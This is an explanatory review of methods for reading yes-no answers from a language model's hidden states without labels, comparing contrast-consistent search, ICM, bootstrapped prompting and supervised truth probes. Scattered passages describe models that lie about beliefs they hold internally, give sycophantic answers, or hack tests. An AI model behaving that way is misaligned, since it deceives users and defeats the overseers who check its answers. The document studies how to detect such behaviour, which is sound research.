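# Recovering Yes-No Answers from a Language Model's Hidden States Without Labels or Generated Text

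## The task and what may be used to solve it

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers, some of which differ systematically between true and false statements. Since 2022 researchers have tried to answer yes-no questions from these numbers alone, with no correct answers to learn from and without using the text the model writes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, set the task in this form, proposed a method and claimed, based on its results, that the task is tractable. Later critics mostly accept that the method often gives right answers on standard test questions, but they dispute what it finds and whether anyone should rely on it for questions that nobody can check.

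### Tokens, hidden states and probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using its previous value and the vectors of other tokens, so after a few layers the vector at the end of a sentence can contain information about the whole sentence. Researchers call the vector for one token at one layer a hidden state, or an activation. The model uses the last layer's hidden states to compute its output, a probability for each possible next token. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can save its hidden states, but a chat window normally doesn't give access to them, so in practice the approach is for people who have the model's weights.

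The notation φ(x) stands for the hidden state that a text x produces, usually at its last token and at one chosen layer. It consists of d numbers and is therefore a point in a d-dimensional space. A probe is a small classifier that takes φ(x) as its input. The usual kind is linear and computes

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b),

where θ is a list of d weights, b is a single number, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. One reads p(x) as the probability that x is true. Geometrically θ is a direction, and the probe sorts texts by how far along that direction their hidden states lie. Training the probe means choosing θ and b; the language model itself stays as it was. The usual reason for keeping the probe so simple is that a more powerful classifier might work out the answer for itself, whereas a weighted sum can do little more than read off what the model has already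 computed.

### The problem as Burns and colleagues set it

The task starts with a trained language model and a set of yes-no questions q1, …, qn, each with a well-defined answer. The goal is to answer every question correctly using only the model's hidden states, φ. Examples include "Are cats mammals?", which depends on a stored fact, and "Is 22+59=237?", which requires arithmetic (the sum is 81). The two possible answers can be any mutually exclusive pair, such as "positive" and "negative" for the tone of a film review. The same set-up can also be used to sort a list of statements into true and false.

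The solver has access to φ itself, not just a table of n vectors, so it may feed the model any text and record the hidden state. Burns and colleagues use this access to present each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and call the two texts a contrast pair. One text is true and the other false, so answering the question means identifying the true one. The solver ends up with a probe that can also answer new questions.

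Experimenters judge whether a probe answers correctly by comparing its answers with reference answers, which record how the world is. But the probe is meant to find out what the model knows or believes, and if it faithfully reported a mistaken belief, it would be marked wrong. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, separates honesty from accuracy, but nobody has a good way to do the same for hidden states. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that no well-defined procedure exists for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think it knows. Accuracy against reference answers is a stand-in for agreement with what the model knows or believes, and it is reasonable only on questions the model is likely to get right.

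Researchers still debate whether language models have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, report that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, and that models' outputs become more predictable from an inferred belief as capability rises. The task does not depend on settling this debate. Farquhar and colleagues consider it enough that something in the model's weights leads to consistently successful predictions and that one would like to access it.

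### Why anyone wants this

The usual way to get true answers from a model is to train it to give them, but common training objectives do not quite aim at truth. A model trained to imitate human writing may learn to repeat common misconceptions. A model trained to get high ratings from people may learn to produce errors that the raters miss. Burns and colleagues add that a chatbot trained to maximise engagement can do better with a compelling falsehood than with the truth. Because the problem in each case is the objective, they do not expect larger models alone to fix it. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, give the same motivation and cite evidence from 2025 that training on human ratings made models more convincing to people without making them more accurate.

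Better raters help only where somebody knows the answer. The companion essay *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (Burns, 2022) describes a hypothetical future model that has learned to predict news articles accurately from their publication dates, even for future dates. Such a model would in some sense know things that no person knows, and nobody has a way to read them out. A method that never uses human answers has no built-in reason to work differently on these questions than on easy ones, so its success on questions people can check is some evidence about how it will do on the rest.

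This would be a strong argument if models handled both sorts of question in the same way, but Burns acknowledges that they may not. He guesses that current models represent roughly "what a human would say is true" and nothing further. If so, a probe can score well on today's test questions by finding what a human would say, which the method was meant to go beyond.

The wider problem is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center posed it in a December 2021 report as the problem of finding out what a model knows when people cannot evaluate that knowledge. They framed it as a worst-case problem, so a proposed method fails if someone can describe a plausible way for training to produce a model on which it would go wrong, whether or not such a model exists yet. Burns and colleagues take an empirical view. They consider a method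 worth having if it makes progress on current models, and they allow it to rely on unproven regularities of neural networks. A reviewer commenting under Burns's essay thinks simple linear probes are unlikely to solve the worst-case problem but might still work in the average case.

The empirical framing excludes models that actively try to obscure their representations, because Burns assumes the model does not do this. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models whose training had given them hidden beliefs that contradicted their statements. Every detector that relied on hidden states or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that lied only because of a prompt. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

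### Why the task might be solvable

Before 2022 it was far from obvious that unlabelled hidden states would let anyone sort true from false better than chance. Burns's essay gives the reasons for hope as three claims:

1. Knowing whether a text is true helps to predict what comes next, so a model that learns to predict text will come to represent truth.
2. The representation is simple enough for a linear probe to read.
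3. Truth obeys logical rules, such as the rule for negation, that few other features obey, so one can recognise it without labels.

It helps to keep the claims apart, because the evidence for them differs in kind and in strength.

On usefulness for prediction, the most detailed work comes from Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They suppose that true statements tend to occur near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. To see what follows, they train small models on sequences of two facts, such as "The capital city of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability ρ both attributes are right; otherwise both are random draws. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores this pattern must hedge on the second attribute every time. One that checks the first fact can be confident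 when it is right and spread its bets when it is wrong. As the number of possible attributes grows, the saving in prediction loss approaches

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits, which is simply the uncertainty about whether the sequence is a true one or a random one. That is a full bit at ρ = 0.5 and only about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99. The small saving was still enough. At ρ = 0.99 a one-layer model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training data, and after about 7,500 a linear classifier could quite abruptly tell true sequences from false.

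It is less clear how far real text follows the pattern. Ravfogel and colleagues used a corpus of 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event mentioned took place. About 2.1% of the mentions were marked "certainly false", and two mentions from the same article were both marked this way about twice as often as independence would predict (0.0009 against 0.00044). These mentions do cluster, but they are rare, and an event that did not take place is not quite the same as a false sentence about it. The behaviour of a full-sized model, Meta's open Llama 3 8B, is more persuasive. It gave the right answer to a factual prompt a probability about 4.5 times lower when the prompt followed false sentences instead of true ones.

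An important limitation of the same work for this task is that "true" in its toy world means whichever attribute occurs most often with a subject in the training data. A model that learned to represent truth this way would also represent a sufficiently widespread misconception as true, so the imitation problem would remain. Ravfogel and colleagues do not claim that this is the only way a model could come to represent truth.

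Even in 2022, it was reasonable to expect that a linear probe could read such features. Word vectors had long shown arithmetic such as "king − man + woman ≈ queen", and researchers had found directions for sentiment. Ravfogel and colleagues report that a linear classifier separates true from altered statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and last layers of Llama 3 8B, though their statements all concerned one relation, the language a person speaks. Results are less consistent across different kinds of question. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a large literature that finds truth linearly readable, but also several studies in which the signal does not carry over cleanly between datasets, tasks or logical forms.

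If the other two claims are right, there is a direction to find, but they don't help find it, because the hidden states also vary with topic, tone, length and much else. The claim about logical rules provides a way to search. If "Yes" is the right answer to a question, then "No" is wrong, so the probabilities that a probe gives to the two texts of a contrast pair should add up to 1. The topic of a question is the same in both texts, so it does not produce opposite readings in this way. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the 2022 method, turns this rule into a quantity to minimise. It therefore depends on the claim that "few other features" follow the rule, but Farquhar and colleagues prove that the rule alone is compatible with any yes-no property of the questions. If models did not represent truth linearly, no probe would work, and anyone with a few known answers would soon notice. It is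 harder to notice that a probe has learned some other property, because it can still appear to work well.

### What the model must already be doing

Burns and colleagues name two preconditions. The model must be able to judge whether the statement is true, and it must actually do so while reading it. They say this amounts to requiring that a small probe would reach high accuracy if it were trained on these hidden states with the correct answers. They add that it is unclear when these conditions hold.

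Capability here means what a model can work out in a single reading. A model may be able to solve a long arithmetic problem by writing out the steps, yet have nothing useful in its hidden states when it has only read the question and a proposed answer. The methods that Canavan and colleagues compare all work without written reasoning, so a probe does not automatically have access to the abilities that recent models gain from long chains of reasoning.

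It is easier to overlook the requirement that the model actually evaluate whether the statement is true. A system that predicts text doesn't generally need to check every sentence it reads. Burns worries that a future model could contain a great deal of knowledge but never use it to evaluate the sentence it is given, much as the game-playing program MuZero has strong concepts of chess and Go that nobody has connected to words.

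Jang and colleagues measured how much asking a model to judge an answer helps a probe tell whether that answer is correct. They had four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters answer questions from four datasets, some in mathematics and some in general knowledge, and then asked the models, "Is the proposed answer correct?" They used the reference answers to fit a linear probe to the last layer at several points in the text. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. AUROC was 0.741 at the end of the proposed answer and 0.812 after the question about correctness, and the probe improved in all fourteen combinations of model and dataset. Most of the signal was therefore present before the question, and asking it added more. Practitioners can get this gain simply by adding a request for a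 judgment to the prompt.

They also checked that the model uses the information the probe reads. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden states at a middle layer pushed the model's answer towards "correct", while random directions had essentially no effect. The hidden states also retained the judgment when the model's answer was wrong. With the question "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the model's own yes or no separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.665, while a probe fitted under that wording reached 0.805. Hidden states are worth using in cases like this. But these probes were trained with labels, so the figures measure how much information is available, and a method without labels may recover less of it.

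### What "without labels" rules out

A label is a correct answer that a person or a dataset has attached to a question. The rule forbids using labels to choose θ and b. Burns and colleagues also forbid relying on the model's own output, even though getting it requires no labels. Burns's reason is that a pretrained model's output is unsupervised only in a weak sense, because it amounts to a prediction of what people would write, and people are often wrong.

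Canavan and colleagues set stricter rules. Training a probe may not rely on the proportion of true answers in the data, the knowledge that every item has an objective answer, or knowledge of other conspicuous features that the probe might learn instead of the answers. Labels may be used only to score the trained probe on separate test questions. That leaves the text of the questions, the model and everything it learned from human writing, and elementary logic, including the fact that "Yes" and "No" can't both be correct.

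Published experiments seldom meet this standard fully, because a practitioner has to make several choices besides θ and b, and knowledge of the answers can influence each one.

| Choice | Made without the answers | Made with them |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Burns and colleagues average over about nine wordings per dataset | For training on very few pairs, they take the wording with the best zero-shot accuracy |
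| Layer | Burns and colleagues use the last layer for their main results | Canavan and colleagues take the layer where CCS does best on a set of school mathematics problems |
| Mix of true and false | Take the questions as they come | Burns and colleagues balance the labels in every dataset |
| Language model | Use a model that has learned only from raw text | Burns and colleagues fine-tune two of their six models on labelled examples of textual inference |
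| Which end of the direction means "true" | Burns and colleagues sketch a way that uses compound statements | They take whichever reading gives the higher test accuracy |

(A zero-shot answer is the one to which the model's output gives the higher probability, with no examples in the prompt. To know how accurate such answers are, one needs the labels.)

Some rows matter more than others. Fine-tuning may be one of the milder breaches, though it looks like the largest. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned their models to make the zero-shot comparison fair, and in a test on product reviews, CCS worked about as well on one of the two models before fine-tuning as after.

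The wording of the prompt is more troublesome because no wording is neutral. Farquhar and colleagues tested three natural wordings with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Accuracy varied between the wordings, and the default did worst. The researchers see no principled reason to prefer one wording to another, and without labels nobody would have known which was most accurate.

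Balancing the data is hard in practice. Someone looking for malicious code in a large collection will have mostly harmless examples, and cannot balance the two groups without first knowing which examples are malicious.

The last row concerns a single bit of information: which of the two groups of questions found by an unlabelled method is the true one. This is far less information than the 600 labels a supervised probe would use on one of Burns and colleagues' typical training sets, but choosing the wrong group turns a probe that is right 85% of the time into one that is right 15% of the time. Using the test labels to choose also means that no probe can score below 50%, an advantage that the zero-shot and supervised methods in the same comparison do not get. The reviewer of Burns's essay objects to this use of the test labels and thinks it weakens the repeated claim that CCS uses no labels.

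## How it differs from asking the model and from training on labels

People can usually get yes-no answers from a language model without using its hidden states. They can ask the model and compare the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No", or, if they already know some of the answers, train on those. Methods such as CCS are meant for cases where neither approach works.

| Method | Uses outputs? | Uses labels? | Uses hidden states? | Where it breaks |
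|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot answers | Yes | No | No | The model favours one answer whatever the question, or repeats a falsehood |
| Calibrated zero-shot answers | Yes | No, but it assumes that half the answers are "Yes" | No | The true split is far from even, or the model repeats a falsehood |
| Internal coherence maximization | Yes | No | No | The model has no ready concept that matches the task |
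| Bootstrapped few-shot prompting | Yes | No | No | A widespread misconception is as consistent as the truth |
| Supervised truth probe | No | Yes | Yes | Labels are wrong or missing, or the new questions are of another kind |
| Easy-to-hard probe | No | On easy questions only | Yes | Hard questions do not use the direction that works on easy ones |
| CCS, PCA on differences | No | No | Yes | Some other feature stands out more than truth |

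### Asking the model

To get a zero-shot answer, one ends the prompt where the answer should come and reads the model's raw scores, called logits, for "Yes" (l₊) and "No" (l₋). The answer is "Yes" if the margin, l₊ − l₋, is above zero. When an answer has several tokens, Burns and colleagues average the log probabilities over them.

The model does not have to write an answer, which avoids the problem of replies without a clear yes or no. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked the open model Qwen3-8B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Although they told it to answer in a single word, 113 of the replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO".

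The problem is more serious when a model favours one answer whatever the question. The smallest model in the same family, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "YES" to all 1,200 conclusions, half of which were valid, so it was right exactly half the time. Its margins were all above zero, but they still tended to be higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones (AUROC 0.887).

Calibration moves the cut-off. Burns and colleagues answer "Yes" only if l₊ > l₋ + γ, and they choose the threshold γ so that half the answers come out as "Yes" and half as "No". Any γ that splits the margins down the middle will do. Suppose six questions have these margins:

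| Question | Margin | Zero-shot | Calibrated, γ = 1.8 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 2.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | 2.2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| D | 1.4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| E | 0.9 | Yes | No | No |
| F | 0.3 | Yes | No | No |

Zero-shot answering gets three of the six right and calibration gets four, both without using the last column. C has a higher margin than D although it should have a lower one, so no threshold can get both right.

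In Burns and colleagues' experiments, calibration raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. For the small model that always answered "YES", centring the margins on their median raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%, the same accuracy Villuri and colleagues got by using labels to fit the threshold.

However, the method assumes that "Yes" and "No" are correct equally often. If "Yes" were correct for five of the six questions above, any even split would get at least two wrong, while the uncalibrated model would get five right. The assumption held in both sets of experiments because the experimenters used balanced sets of questions. Estimating the model's bias from prompts that contain placeholder text instead of real content avoids the assumption, but this reached only 55.9% on the logic task.

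Calibration also cannot help when the ranking is wrong. Villuri and colleagues tried arbitrary answer symbols, with "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise. Under one ordering of the options, the AUROC of a 4-billion-parameter model fell to 0.03, which means its ranking was almost completely reversed. False text in the prompt can also reduce accuracy. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, most of their models were largely unaffected, but the calibrated accuracy of UnifiedQA, a model built for question answering, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%.

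### Letting the model label its own examples

Models usually answer better when the prompt contains a few answered examples, a technique called few-shot prompting. Normally somebody has to supply correct answers for the examples. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had the model supply them instead. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of true-or-false labels, covering a whole dataset, that maximises

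U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D).

The sum measures how well the labels predict one another. It uses the probability that the model gives to the label yᵢ of each example xᵢ when the prompt contains all the other examples and their labels. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both labelled "True". The number α sets the balance between the sum and I(D). Without I(D), giving every example the same label can score very well.

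Trying every possible labelling would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step. It starts with a handful of examples, typically eight, and labels them at random. At each step it picks an example, gives it whichever label the model finds more probable given the other labelled examples, and fixes any contradictions this causes. ICM keeps the new label if U rises, and sometimes even if U falls, though the chance of this shrinks with the size of the drop and as the search goes on. The search can return to examples it has already labelled, so it can correct early mistakes.

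Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Logical consistency only requires that each statement and its reverse get different labels. The labelling that calls honesty and correct code more harmless scores highest because the model assigns those labels high probability and each label makes the other more likely. ICM also avoids the sign ambiguity of unlabelled probes because its labels are the words "True" and "False", which already have meaning for the model.

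Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 models on ICM's labels and got 77.0% accuracy at judging solutions to school mathematics problems, compared with 78.1% using the reference labels. On TruthfulQA the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. On Alpaca, where the task is to pick the more helpful and harmless of two replies, ICM's labels gave 68.0% and ordinary human labels 65.5%. They also report that ICM beat CCS by a large margin on all three datasets. Finally, they trained an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model trained on ICM's labels. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels, though lower on mathematics and coding.

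Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, give reasons to discount some of this. The TruthfulQA result relied on label information, because ICM's consistency rule for that dataset requires two answers to the same question to share a label whenever their correct labels match. If London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers to one question, the algorithm has to give all four the same label, so one obviously wrong city reveals that the others are wrong too. Wen and colleagues also ended their prompts with a stray space, which may have lowered the scores that ICM was compared with.

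Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM as well. On Alpaca, its label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the run had labelled 256 examples. Someone without labels would not have known when to stop. ICM is also slow because the number of passes through the model grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end graphics processors.

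Their own alternative is bootstrapped few-shot prompting, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Get zero-shot answers for a random batch of questions.
2. Put eight of these questions into a prompt with the model's own answers, half "True" and half "False", and use it to answer a new batch.
3. Repeat with the new answers and a longer prompt, for instance with 128 examples.

They then added a consistency rule that counts only the highest-scoring of several conflicting answers as true. This combination closed 83–100% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and prompting with many correctly labelled examples. Examples with random labels already closed 53–93% of that gap, so much of the gain cannot come from information in the labels. A likely explanation comes from Villuri and colleagues, who found that few-shot prompting had much the same effect as calibration. When they gave their smallest model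 four correctly answered examples, its accuracy rose to about 81%, mostly because the margins shifted until they were centred on zero. The ranking of the questions by margin changed much less.

These successes came from training sets of about 2,000 examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, training on correct labels gained roughly another 10 percentage points, while most of the label-free methods gained nothing or collapsed. They suspect that training on so many labels teaches the model something new, which no label-free method can do.

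ICM and bootstrapping need no labeled data, but they produce all their labels from the model's output probabilities. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical account of such methods, calls the whole pipeline semi-supervised because the search uses no labels but relies on a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text. A consistently held misconception can be just as coherent as the truth, and Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their techniques to elicit superhuman knowledge from a powerful model. The methods also cannot find a concept that the model does not readily apply to the task. When Wen and colleagues tested ICM on a dataset in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, it did no better than guessing.

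### Training a probe on correct answers

A supervised truth probe has the same form as an unlabelled one, but labels decide θ and b. Let y be 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Training minimises

L(θ, b) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log p(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(xᵢ))],

which is small when the probe gives high probabilities to true statements and low ones to false statements. The labels also settle which end of the direction means "true". Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers of hidden states to detect false statements in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). In the same year Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth*, presented evidence that models represent the truth of simple statements linearly. Such probes are now the usual ceiling for methods without labels, because they show how much a linear probe can get out of the same hidden states.

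Later researchers have mostly tested whether probes still work on statements unlike those they were trained on. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained only on simple statements also worked well on logical variations and question answering. They report that a consistent truth direction appears only in more capable models. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), however, probes performed much worse when a few added steps made statements within a single subject harder.

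How well a probe generalizes also depends on the kinds of falsehood in its training data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any of five types of truth worked on the other four, but they missed sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on another unusual kind of lie had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary types, so it usually scored false statements as truer than true ones. A probe trained on all the domains at once did well on each of them. So these models do have a direction that works generally, but training on a narrow dataset may not find it.

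A probe trained on labels can also learn any feature that correlates with the right answer. Villuri and colleagues had models write out conclusions and trained probes to predict which were correct. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness on new material better than the hidden states did (AUROC 0.947 against 0.818). The models tended to fail by writing fragments, so most of the errors were visible in the text.

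More fundamentally, labels are limited by what people know. If people are wrong about a question, training pushes the probe towards their mistake, even when the model has the right answer. In one of Wen and colleagues' tasks, identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, annotators labelled 48 training examples with only 53.8% accuracy. With the reference labels, a 70-billion-parameter model reached about 80%, so human labels would have been a poor guide to what it could do.

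Even with correct labels, a probe might learn what a well-informed person would say rather than what is true, because either would fit the labels equally well. Bao and colleagues concede that their probes probably capture the overlap between accepted belief and fact.

People also know many things that a given model does not. Labels for questions about these things train a probe to find a difference that the hidden states may not contain. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) reduce this problem by training mostly on questions for which the model's most likely answer is correct. This brings the labels closer to what the model knows, but it requires both correct answers and the model's outputs.

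Easy-to-hard generalisation tries to overcome the shortage of labels by training on easy questions with known answers and applying the result to hard ones. This can mean fine-tuning the whole model or training only a probe. Canavan and colleagues trained their probe on statements that one number is larger than another, then used it to judge solutions to mathematics problems. Adding more sets of simple statements made little difference in early tests. An easy-to-hard probe needs no labels for the target questions, does not depend on how many of them have the answer yes, and has no sign ambiguity.

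Training a probe on easy labels relies on the model using the same direction for easy and hard questions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* gives evidence that this can fail, since performance dropped after a few steps were added. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on comparisons of numbers, which have no political content, but on politicians' statements it followed political leaning more closely than accuracy. Easy labels also don't show what happens where human and model knowledge differ, because on easy questions they agree.

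### When a probe and the model disagree

Probes often score a little higher than the model's own answers. It is tempting to conclude that the model knows the truth and says something else. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined this inference by comparing supervised probes with zero-shot answers from two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three datasets. BoolQ contains general yes-no questions, SciQ science exam questions, and CREAK true and false factual claims. For GPT-J the accuracies in per cent were:

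| | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| Probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |
| Weighted average of the two | 62.7 | 90.5 | 71.3 |

Liu and colleagues then looked at how confident the probe and the model were when the two disagreed. They call it confabulation when the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure, and heterogeneity when the probe and the model do well on different questions. They call it "deception", a term from earlier work that they use without claiming any intent, when the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong. If models were hiding what they knew, such cases should be common. Only CREAK had an appreciable number, and the probe also made many errors there. On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse.

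Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration, meaning that when it gave an answer 70% probability, the answer was right about 70% of the time. This is expected, because the probe had trained on many labelled examples while the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of examples, it did better than the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but worse by 1.7 on BoolQ. In a talk on the study, Casper (2023) said that the fine-tuned model also did better than probes trained with a contrast-consistency objective instead of labels, a result that is not in the paper.

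The study used one prompt per experiment, and the researchers think better prompts would change the results, especially on CREAK. An accuracy of 50.4% is also about what one would expect from a model that nearly always gives the same answer.

Gekhman and colleagues make the best case for the opposing view. For a given scoring method, they define a model's knowledge of a fact as the fraction of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct answer scores higher. A model has hidden knowledge if some score based on its internal computations does clearly better than every score based on its output probabilities. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions covering spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with up to 1,000 sampled answers per question. A probe using the model's internal computations beat the best output score in all twelve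 combinations of model and question type, by an average of 40% in relative terms. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma and only 14% for Llama.

When asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma was most likely to answer "BMW", which makes an engine called B58. The probe ranked both "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" above every wrong answer. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though Gemma never gave it in 1,000 samples.

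A misplaced threshold cannot explain this result, because Gekhman and colleagues compare answers to the same question, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change their order. Unequal training could still explain it, since the probe learned from about 2,000 labelled questions of the same four types, whereas the output scores came from prompts alone. The experiment shows that the hidden states contain usable information about these facts that the outputs don't express. It doesn't show whether a fine-tuned model would have expressed it.

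Villuri and colleagues propose comparing how well the margin and a probe rank the same items. If the margin ranks them well, the problem is the threshold, and calibration will fix it. If the probe ranks them well but the margin is near 0.5, the hidden states contain information that the output doesn't reflect. If both are near 0.5, there is nothing for a linear probe to recover. On the logic task, the probe scored 0.964 and the margin 0.887 in the smallest model, but the gap shrank in the 8-billion-parameter model, where they scored 0.989 and 0.980. Most of what looked like hidden knowledge was therefore already in the output probabilities. The task was synthetic, however, and results may differ for factual recall of the kind Gekhman and colleagues tested.

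A probe may also find what the model is going to say. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) used labelled probes to look in hidden states for what a model knows about whether a mathematics problem can be solved, and for what it says about this. The two lay along different directions, and what the model says was easier to read in every model tested. Methods without labels may therefore find what the model says instead of what it knows, because they have no direct way to choose the one that is harder to read.

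A probe that is more accurate than the model's answers is weak evidence of concealed knowledge unless it also outperforms the model's calibrated outputs, a simple classifier of the visible text, and a model that has learned from the same examples. Few published comparisons include all three.

### Choosing a method

Training on labels is the better choice for anyone who can label a few hundred questions of the kind they care about and trusts those labels. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning often gives better answers than a probe. A supervised probe takes much less compute to train and doesn't change the model, so it is a good choice for checking many statements at once.

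Zero-shot answering is the place to start when there are no labels. It takes a single pass per question and works through any service that reveals token probabilities. Calibration is worth adding if there is good reason to expect about as many "Yes" answers as "No". Otherwise it is safer to rank the items by margin and check those near the top first. If the zero-shot answers are poor, bootstrapped prompting is a sensible next step. It is easier to recommend than ICM because it takes less computation and is easier to reproduce.

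Easy-to-hard training suits people who know the answers to a field's easy questions but not its hard ones. They should include several kinds of easy question and, if possible, a few of medium difficulty to see how fast accuracy falls as questions get harder.

A probe trained without labels makes most sense when no trustworthy labels exist and there is a specific reason to distrust the model's outputs, such as training that rewarded pleasing answers. It requires access to the model's weights, and nothing in its output indicates when it has found the wrong feature. Even when a probe is justified, it takes almost no extra work to get calibrated zero-shot answers to the same questions, and comparing the two sets shows which answers depend on the probe alone.

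## Turning questions into pairs of hidden states

A probe trained without labels has only hidden states to learn from, so the texts that produce them largely determine what it can find. Burns and colleagues prepare their data in four steps, and later researchers have mostly kept to them:

1. Turn the dataset into questions with two possible answers.
2. Write each question out twice, once with each answer, to get a contrast pair (x⁺, x⁻).
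3. Run each text through the model separately and save the last token's hidden state at a chosen layer. This gives φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).
4. Subtract the average of all the φ(x⁺) from each φ(x⁺), and the average of all the φ(x⁻) from each φ(x⁻).

### Writing out both answers

For the question "Are cats mammals?", x⁺ is "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x⁻ is "Are cats mammals? No". Either answer can go in x⁺, as long as the choice is the same for every question. In Burns and colleagues' film-review prompts, x⁺ is the text that ends with "negative".

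Datasets with more than two possible answers take more work. DBpedia, for example, sorts short texts into 14 topics. Burns and colleagues keep the correct topic, draw a wrong one at random from the other 13, and shuffle the two into "choice 1" and "choice 2". This requires labels, because two topics drawn at random would include the correct one only one time in seven. Canavan and colleagues avoid the problem by asking whether a given claim is true, so the answer is "Yes" or "No" wherever the claim came from.

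Burns and colleagues put a space, a line break or a separator token between the question and the answer, depending on the model. Farquhar and colleagues discard a pair if either text is longer than 512 tokens. This is sensible because cutting off the end of a long text would remove the answer.

### Why not let the model answer?

Each text in a contrast pair already includes an answer, "Yes" or "No", and the model doesn't generate anything. Even a model that would say "Yes" to every question has to process both texts, one true and one false. If the model generated its own answer, there would be only one text and nothing to compare it to.

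A contrast pair also puts the answer at a known position, whereas the position of an answer in generated text is hard to predict. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses probes to detect false statements in generated text, reports that hidden states at the last token are often noisy because models drift off the subject or repeat themselves after answering. It therefore uses the last token of the first generated sentence, by which point the model has often given its answer.

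Another option is to use the hidden state at the end of the question, before any answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that at the final layer this state feeds the model's output directly. A probe there would probably recover little beyond the zero-shot answer.

Writing the answer into the prompt doesn't fully separate the hidden state from the output, since the state after a wrong answer may still help predict what usually follows wrong answers. Burns and colleagues therefore tried a case where the output should be little use. They gave DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words, product reviews, each preceded by a sentence calling it positive or negative, so the text ended with the review instead of the answer. A calibrated method based on the output at the last token got 71.6% right, while CCS got 93.7% using the hidden states at the same token. This was one model on an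 easy task, but it shows that the answer doesn't have to come last for CCS to work.

### Choosing the wording

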